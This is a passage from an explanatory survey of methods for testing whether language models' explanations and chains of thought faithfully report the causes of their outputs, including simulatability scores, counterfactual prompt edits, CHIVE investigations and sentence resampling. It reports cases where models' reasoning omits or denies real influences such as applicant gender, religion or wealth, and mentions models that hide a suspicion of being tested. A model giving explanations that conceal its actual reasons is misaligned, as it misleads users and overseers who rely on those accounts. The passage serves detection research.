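- An article about a new bridge contains all four units. The model's summary gives the event, the date and the cost but no quote, so precision is 3/4.
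- An article about an election also contains all four, and so does the summary. Precision is 1.
- An article about a storm quotes nobody. It is not usable, and the tester ignores it.

The explanation's precision is $(0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875$, which includes partial credit for the bridge summary. Under the set definition, the score would be 0.5, because the bridge summary lacks a quote and falls outside the predicted set, so only one of the two predictions is right. If the bridge and election articles have a cosine similarity of 0.4, the explanation's generality is 0.6.

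Advice needs an extra step because the input and output contain different kinds of units. In a medical question, for example, the patient describes symptoms and the model suggests treatments. The researchers therefore sort the units of a medical explanation into patient details, which they use to decide whether an altered question is usable, and suggestions, which they use to measure precision. Travel advice would work the same way, with "tight budget" as a detail and "take the train" as a suggestion.

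### Results for news summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues tested the method on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and on patients' questions to a Taiwanese health website. In the human study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, the explanations and three altered inputs per explanation, and split the explanations into units. Student annotators then checked which units appeared in the altered inputs and the new outputs. In a larger automatic study of three other models, GPT-4 Turbo also did the checking. That study used 50 explanations per condition and five altered inputs per explanation.

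These are the precision scores:

| Task | Explanation written | GPT-4 Turbo (human-rated) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Before the output | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| News summary | After the output | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

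Explanations of summaries scored higher than explanations of medical advice in nearly every comparison, though Llama's explanations written after the output scored 0.66 on both tasks. The researchers conclude that models' explanations are better on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

The effect of the order of output and explanation is less clear. For medical advice, explanations written after the output scored higher than those written before it in both studies. For summaries, they scored higher in the human study but lower for all three models in the automatic one. The researchers suggest that reasoning first suits summarization, but they rely on the automatic results for this. The two studies used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The human study also had fewer than 80 usable summaries across both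 orders.

Generality also differed between the tasks, at about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 to 0.26 for medical advice in the human study. This gap came largely from the prompts. The summary prompts included instructions to describe only abstract themes and a warning of a heavy penalty for being too specific, while the medical prompts included a request to name the patient's details.

The intermediate steps worked much better for news:

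| Step | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| Altered inputs usable, according to annotators | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Agreement between two people (Cohen's kappa) | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between a person and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which supports using it as a judge. But splitting the medical explanations was unreliable. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation offered this as a cause.

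The losses were larger in the automatic study. Only 55 to 122 of the 250 altered medical questions per condition were usable, and up to 26 of the 50 explanations had no usable question. The medical scores therefore cover only the explanations for which GPT-4 Turbo could write a matching question, and these explanations may not be typical.

### Why the medical scores were low

As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation while it wrote the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores come from models not following their own explanations rather than from the evaluation.

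The check shows that the judges can find the suggestions when they are present, but not that the model should have repeated them. The researchers give the example of a person who has chest pain during exercise. A model might suggest warming up properly, but if the person adds that they have started taking a supplement high in caffeine, it may tell them to stop taking it instead. The new question contains every detail in the old explanation, so it can be used in the test, and the change of advice lowers precision. But the supplement is a good reason to change the advice, and the first explanation may have been accurate.

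Random variation could also lower the score. Suppose a complaint has six sensible suggestions and the model mentions three at random each time. An explanation that lists the three from the first answer would have an expected precision of 0.5 even on the identical question, which is close to the human-rated score of 0.51. Testers should first rerun the original input several times and calculate precision on those outputs. If it is already 0.5, a score of 0.5 on altered inputs is not evidence against the explanation.

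### What a high score can hide

A high score is also ambiguous. Almost any summary of a news article reports the main event, so the explanation "include the main event" will have high precision whichever model wrote the summary. A reader who hadn't seen the explanation would make the same prediction.

The score also measures only what an output includes. If a model explains that it leaves out quotes, the tester cannot score this, because the predicted set includes every text with the required units, no matter what else the text contains. A model that copied the whole article as its "summary" would get a precision of 1 for any explanation.

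The rule about usable inputs causes a more serious problem when the explanation gives a reason. Suppose a model recommends the train to everyone, and its explanation to the parent cites the tight budget. Every usable altered request mentions a tight budget, and every new page recommends the train, so precision is 1 even though the budget made no difference. A request with a generous budget would reveal this, but the rule excludes it. The earlier test, which deleted the budget line and compared how often the model recommended the train, does not have this weakness.

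An explanation can omit a cause without lowering its precision. If a travel company's standing instructions tell the model to favor rail, those instructions are present in every run, so an explanation that never mentions them can still have perfect precision. An omitted cause that varies between requests can lower the score. If the parent's remark about loving trains was decisive, new requests without it might get a different recommendation. The tester would see low precision but would not know whether it came from an omitted cause, a false reason or random variation.

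### Comparing with a predictor that has not seen the explanation

A baseline accounts for predictions that anyone could make. The tester also asks for each prediction without the explanation, as in Hase and Potts's control, and credits the explanation only with the improvement in accuracy.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the improvement into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question. It predicts the answer to the altered question and then does so again with the explanation. If $\text{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions,

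$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG was $9.55/27.5 \approx 35\%$.

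The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, all with two possible answers. Six of the seven datasets were tables turned into text, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The altered questions came from other rows of the same table that differed in at most two features. Using real rows avoids the contradictions that changing one feature alone can create, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

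NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. In absolute terms, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results varied between datasets, from an average of 6% on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on predicting diabetes, and a few were negative. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and the reason given was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve.

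For roughly 5% to 15% of each model's explanations, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, but it counts them whether or not the predictors were right beforehand, so the figure probably includes some questions that were hard to predict.

### What the gain measures

A positive NSG shows that explanations contain useful information, but the size of the score depends on several choices by the tester.

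How much explanations improve accuracy depends on the predictor. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalizing, with explanations removing about 34% and 23% of the errors, respectively. Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't occur. When the model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. An explanation might reduce this error just by making the original answer seem well founded, even if the stated reasons were false.

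The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Qwen3-0.6B had the smallest gain in its family under the usual baseline, but the largest when the baseline predictor saw only the altered question and not the model's original answer. The model gave the same answer to almost everything, so most of the information a predictor needed was in that answer rather than in the explanation.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. These replacements helped nearly as much. For the Claude 4.5 models, NSG was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining difference shows that models have privileged self-knowledge. Either way, most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which features usually matter for heart disease. An explanation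 can therefore raise a predictor's accuracy without reporting anything specific to the model it describes.

Even a perfect explanation may not lead to a perfect score, because the model's answers vary between runs. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which actually scored 35.6%. Randomness therefore explains only part of the shortfall on these questions. It would probably explain more for free text if the predictor had to predict the content of one particular page.

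So far, studies have used the measure only on fixed answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* used it again in September 2026, on multiple-choice questions.

### Do explanations help people?

The predictors in that study were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the comparison with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

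With explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the usual margin of error for a difference between two independent batches would be about five points either way, and the gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Matching each guess with its counterpart in the other phase might narrow that margin. A large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is dangerous for anyone who relies on explanations to decide when to trust a model.

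The type of follow-up question made a large difference:

| How the follow-up was made | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| A background assumption was reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts were added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word was replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A quantifier was changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

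The last row shows why a baseline is necessary. Participants reached 84% accuracy with explanations and 82% without them. On its own, the 84% would look as good as the best precision that Chen and colleagues found on yes-or-no questions. Many follow-ups were so close to the original that people could repeat GPT-4's first answer. Explanations gave people no overall benefit on questions written by language models, the kind used in both earlier simulatability studies.

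The participants' notes suggest that they predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct guess.

Language models benefited far more from explanations than people did. Over a broader set of explanations, the average gain was about 31 points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On questions people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, while two random guessers would agree about half the time. A high NSG from language-model predictors is therefore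 weak evidence that the explanations help human readers.

### Using a baseline with free text

Hong and Roth (2026) later moved the comparison a little closer to free text in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages in a few words or declined to answer. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, and the researchers counted how often the prediction matched the answer exactly.

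Chains of thought raised the exact-match rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4.5 points. Automatically computed highlights of whole sentences raised it by 10 to 17 points, but highlights of single words were almost useless.

Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but they also improved predictions of the other models' answers by about 18, so most of the gain came from what they revealed about the passage. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already stated that the passage did not mention such an office. That statement nearly gives away the answer, whether or not the reasoning describes how the model worked.

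Exact matching works for short answers but not for a page of advice, so a tester can instead ask the predictor yes-or-no questions about the page, such as "Will it recommend the train?" or "Will it leave out the price of flights?" The second question tests for an omission, which the atomic-unit score ignores. Because the same request can produce different pages, the tester should measure how often the behavior appears for each altered request, for instance by sampling 20 pages and counting the answer as "yes" if more than half show it.

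The altered requests should include some that lack the stated reason. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests, half with a tight budget and half with a generous one, and the model has explained that it recommended the train because money was tight. Without the explanation, a predictor is right about the train for 65 requests. With it, the predictor is right for 85, so

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57.$$

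Now suppose the model recommends the train to everyone. A predictor that relies on the explanation will predict the plane for the 50 generous budgets and be wrong each time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and NSG is about −0.43. The same explanation would have received the maximum atomic-unit score of 1.

The tester should also measure how well the predictor does with an explanation that another model wrote for the same recommendation. If that explanation helps just as much, the original may contain only general knowledge about cheap travel. Even with this baseline, the test covers only the features that the tester chose to vary. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline on real conversations, where an investigating model proposes the changes.

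## Finding the causes of an output that its explanation leaves out

A tester who checks an explanation by using it to predict outputs will mostly vary the input features it mentions, and so may never test a cause it omits. The alternative is to first find out what changes the output, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

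### Comparing influence with mentions

Their method has five steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages. It then writes versions of the question that each change or remove one concept.
2. The tested model answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
3. The tester measures how much each concept affects the answers. With $P$ as the distribution of answers to the original question, and $P_v$ as the distribution for edited version $v$, the causal effect of concept $C$ is the average KL divergence over the $n$ versions that edit it:

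$$\text{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \text{KL}(P_v \,\|\, P).$$

4. GPT-4o reads the explanations. The share that imply $C$ influenced the answer is the explanation-implied effect, $\text{EE}(C)$.
5. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

A question may contain only a few concepts, so the researchers estimate the effects for all the questions in the dataset together. They assume that concepts of the same type, such as social identity, have effects of similar size.

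One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent", and one of the options is "undetermined". Each cell gives the causal effect, followed by the share of explanations that imply an influence:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
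|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that both men's actions were open to interpretation. When the researchers removed mentions of the men's wealth, it often picked the man asking for help. The actions were just as ambiguous, so ambiguity can't be the whole reason for the original answer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

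The individual effects are more informative than the score. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mention wealth, which had about three quarters as much effect as the men's actions. Claude's three effects are equal to two decimal places, so they have almost no variation for its explanations to correlate with. Its score of 0.45 must come from differences too small to appear in the table and from what the statistical model learned on other questions.

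Across 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals for GPT-3.5 (0.42 to 1.00) and GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86) overlap too much to conclude that GPT-3.5 is more faithful. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, at 0.30 to 0.50. One of these questions described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

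KL divergence is never negative, so a model's general sensitivity to wording also counts as an effect, and values of 0.03 or 0.04 may reflect only that sensitivity. Yang and colleagues ran a published test of demographic bias on two Llama models and found large raw effects, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase of the same size.

Only step 3 needs a fixed list of answers. For travel advice, a tester could replace the KL divergence with the change in how often the model does something, such as recommending the train. The absolute difference between the two rates is safer than a KL divergence calculated directly from the counts, which is infinite if, for example, none of 20 original pages recommends the plane and one edited page does.

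Step 4 also needs a change, because a page of advice gives reasons for several decisions. The judge should count only the reasons given for recommending the train. Suppose deleting the remark about loving trains lowers the rate of train recommendations from 90% to 40%, but only one explanation in 20 mentions the remark. The remark has a large effect that the explanations almost always leave out.

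### Proposing causes automatically

*Walk the Talk?* tests each concept that GPT-4o finds in a question. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for factors that influence a model's decisions over a whole dataset but rarely appear as reasons in its chain of thought:

1. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes concepts that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone. For each concept, it describes how to add it to an input and how to remove it. It does not see the tested model's answers.
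2. The tester drops any concept that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary reasoning.
3. For each remaining concept, a language model writes two versions of every input, one that promotes the concept and one that diminishes it. The tested model makes one decision on each.
4. The tester counts the inputs for which the two decisions differ. If the model accepts $b$ inputs only in the first version and $c$ only in the second, McNemar's test uses

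$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

5. The tester reports a concept if the result is significant after correction for the number of concepts, and if the reasoning cites the concept in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

General sensitivity to wording should flip about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so it should not produce a significant result here. However, an edit that accidentally changes something else could still produce one. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a language model check the edits, and discarded 42% of the proposed concepts.

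They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. These are the main factors that influenced decisions without appearing in the reasoning:

| Factor that made acceptance more likely | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being female | 5 models | 5 models | 3 models |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 5 models | 2 models | 4 models |
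| Good English | – | 3 models | – |
| Formal tone | – | 2 models | – |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model | – |
| Speaking Spanish | 1 model | – | – |

"Bias" here means any systematic influence, fair or unfair. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. About a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a stricter test. Perhaps the intervals don't account for the pairing of the inputs.

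In one pair of loan applications, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over the 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

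However, not every flip was due to religion. A difference of 3.7 points means about 92 more flips in one direction than in the other, and the reported p-value implies roughly 350 flips in total. Chance could account for about 260 of them. If so, a model that cited religion exactly when it made the difference would cite it in only about a quarter of the flips, and the influence would still count as unmentioned under the 30% threshold. Falling below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of omission by itself. Claude's rate of 12.4% is about half that of such a model, though, so its reasoning probably did omit some real influences.

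The method can also miss some of the worst cases, because it counts a concept as cited, and so discards it, even when the reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background did affect the decision, such a denial misleads a reader more than leaving the background out would.

To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favor or disfavor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. They suggest extending it to open-ended tasks by replacing acceptance with another measurement, such as a quality score or a count of mentions. For a yes-or-no behaviour, such as recommending the train, the method could still use McNemar's test.

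### Investigating real conversations

In both of these studies, the researchers knew in advance which decision they wanted to explain. A tester reading free text may first have to notice that something needs explaining. Karvonen and colleagues automate this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which they run mostly on prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots:

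1. **Sample.** The tested model writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. After each edit, the tested model writes another 30 responses, and a separate model applies the fixed question to each.
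4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one conversation, a user asks Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. Calling `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma describes the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renames `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma makes this mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

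The other edits narrow down the cause:

| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max` | 17% |
| Rename only `min` | 7% |
| Rename both to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |

The mistake is common when the two names together suggest the ends of a range. The rest of the script has little or no effect, since the mistake is about as common without it.

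The investigator's report lists "I am deliberately avoiding calling out a bug" as a refuted hypothesis, even though asking for bugs halved the rate of the mistake. This illustrates why Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the truth rather than the investigator's explanations. They turn these effects into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15, and discard anything in between.

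The method also works on outputs much further from a fixed answer, where the possible results can't be listed in advance. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing "I'm hooked on" to "I love" kept the story a comedy.

The investigator chooses the behaviour after reading the same 30 responses used to calculate the original rate, so someone using a threshold well below 50 points should measure that rate on a new set of responses. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the tested model.

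### Predicting the edits with and without help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true, with or without one of the tools.

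The score was AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included such a link for only 3 of 479 true claims. This result does not cover methods that intervene on activations, which the researchers excluded because changing activations comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

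Training worked better. The researchers showed two Qwen models their own conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about what an edit would change. On new investigations, including some from simulated red-teaming conversations, both models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC. The larger model learned from investigations it ran on itself, so it was not simply copying a stronger model.

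The ability also carried over to hint tests, which were not part of the training. In one test, a user asks who is to blame in a Reddit story and adds their own opinion. Before training, the smaller model always answered that its verdict would change without that opinion. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still gave this answer in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, so it improved less than its AUROC suggests.

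The researchers also trained the models to write full explanations based on the investigators' reports. Other language models, the simulators, then used these explanations to predict whether the claims were true. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, which could already predict well from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific but often wrong statements about edits. In the Reddit test, the smaller model had learned to mention the user's opinion but not to recognise when it had an effect. It named the opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 82% of those where it did not.

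Explanations from the untrained models did not help the simulators. Explanations did help in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but mostly in classifying people described by a few features, whereas CHIVE selects surprising behaviours and mistakes in open-ended responses. The benefit from explanations of ordinary advice may fall somewhere in between.

### Reasoning that omits the cause

Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. One user asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it called the show a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

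So the reasoning left out an important cause, the show's position on the list. Its fame may still have contributed. A tester could check this by putting a less famous show first and seeing whether the model picks it just as often.

Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model portrayed Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. Replacing his name with a fictional one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to 3 of 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson seems to have overridden the request. Most of this reasoning contained no false reason, but a reader could not have predicted the story from it.

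These are selected examples. They show that such omissions occur without planted hints, but not how common they are.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

Models might have information about their own processing that an outside observer lacks (privileged access). If so, asking a model why it did something could reveal causes that nobody else would think to test.

Evidence conflicts on whether models explain their own behavior better than other models do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations of themselves scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than other models' explanations on Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures how much an explanation improves predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about one of the two models, then repeated this with claims about the other.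 In both cases, the model being described predicted the effects of edits no better than the other model did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared written explanations from untrained models, and the outside model knew little about the other model beyond its answer. Karvonen and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions after the outside model had seen thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. An advantage in the first comparison could disappear in the second simply because the outside model can learn the other model's habits.

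The advantage was also small. At GPT-5.2's baseline accuracy of 72.5%, 4.3 points of gain correspond to about 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred. The CHIVE experiment used about 1,400 to 1,500 claims per model, too few to reliably detect a difference of that size, so the two results are compatible.

The conflict with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is harder to explain. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage at predicting its own behavior may be fragile, or that varied conversations require more training before it appears.

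The task format may be another reason. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen can in effect just answer the question, which takes one token. Llama has to predict what Qwen would answer, including Qwen's mistakes. No such shortcut exists for predicting how often a behaviour will appear in 30 long responses to an edited prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats privileged access and monitoring one's own decision process as separate conditions, and this shortcut would give Qwen privileged access without the monitoring.

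Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's explanations can track changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour, using examples of how it behaved before the training, while keeping that behaviour from drifting far. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice hints and 82% on Reddit verdicts. The match was weakest, at 63%, on refusals, which was the task closest to free text, with a judge identifying refusals from free-form responses.

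A model's advantage may come from similarity instead of special access to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models were better at predicting similar models but gained nothing further from predicting themselves. Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Llama-3-8B described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. A model's account of its own reasons is therefore best used as a source of ideas about which edits to try.

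### Causes that these methods miss

Prompt edits can only reveal causes that someone can change cleanly in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that suspects it is being tested but does not say so. An investigator can remove clues that might cause the suspicion, but cannot remove the suspicion directly. A habit from training that affects every response is also hard to detect, because no prompt edit produces a response without it for comparison.

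Someone also has to think of the cause. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is rarely the main obstacle, since a frontier model can usually guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 attempts. Their evidence comes from two Claude models that read descriptions of four strange behaviours whose causes researchers had already published. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. But somebody had already found each of these causes, so they are a poor sample of causes that nobody has considered.

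Interacting causes make it misleading to change one thing at a time. In the `randomNum` example, renaming only `max` reduces the mistake by 70 points and renaming only `min` reduces it by 80, although renaming both reduces it by just 84. Each name looks like nearly the whole cause. A tester can separate the two by measuring all four combinations. Relative to neutral names, `min` alone adds 14 points and `max` alone adds 4, so the combination accounts for the remaining 66:

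$$87 - 17 - 7 + 3 = 66.$$

Removing one possible cause at a time can miss redundant causes, such as two passages that both name the city of a company's new office, because the output stays the same when either one is removed. Testing every combination of removals solves this and takes only four prompts for two causes, but ten possible causes would require 1,024.

CHIVE's results describe behaviours with fairly clear causes because the researchers filtered out the others. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, and 1,294 remained after filtering. The filters removed claims whose causes were vague, claims that did not hold when an agent made the same edit in different words, and claims whose edits changed several things at once. Small changes in a prompt can switch a character's name from "Sarah" to "Anna" for no apparent reason, for example. The main results also held on the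 unfiltered claims, but even those came only from behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses. Someone who has to explain a particular page of advice can't choose a more stable behaviour, and may find that no single edit accounts for the advice.

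## Testing reasoning written before a free-text output

Editing the prompt can show which parts of a request changed the advice. But many models now reason in writing before they produce the page of advice, and this reasoning may also affect what they recommend. In the early-answering test by Lanham and colleagues, the tester cuts this reasoning short and prompts the model for an answer letter. A page of travel advice has no answer letter, so the tester can instead let the model finish both the reasoning and the page from the cut, and repeat this many times.

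### Replacing one sentence of the reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use this idea to measure how much a single sentence matters:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and choose a sentence $S_i$.
2. Keep only the text before $S_i$ and have the model write 100 continuations, each with a final answer. In each one, a new sentence $T_i$ takes the place of $S_i$.
3. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, and have the model write another 100.
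4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

If $A'_i$ is the answer without the original sentence and $A_i$ the answer with it, the resampling importance of the sentence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(A'_i) \,\|\, p(A_i)\right].$$

This score is too low when the model simply makes the same point again. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning:

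$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_i)\right].$$

Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, the median for their dataset.

Suppose the reasoning behind the travel advice contains the sentence "The budget is tight, so price matters most", and 90 of the 100 continuations that keep it recommend the train. When the tester cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and resamples, 80 of 100 continuations recommend the train, so the resampling importance is only 0.04. But in 80 of those 100, the model immediately makes the same point about price, and 72 of these 80 recommend the train. Only 8 of the other 20 do. Compared with those 20, keeping the sentence raises the rate from 40% to 90%, which gives a counterfactual importance of 0.75.

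The filter leaves only 20 continuations in this example, so the 40% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Embeddings can also miss a reversal, so the filter may throw out continuations in which the model wrote "The budget isn't tight".

*Thought Anchors* used the final answer to a maths problem as its outcome variable. The researchers studied 20 chains of thought by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They first forced an answer after each sentence and found that calculations mattered most. When they used resampling instead, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more. Once the model has chosen a plan, the calculations tend to follow anyway, so removing one changes little. Forcing an answer early understates the plan's importance because the model has not yet carried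 it out.

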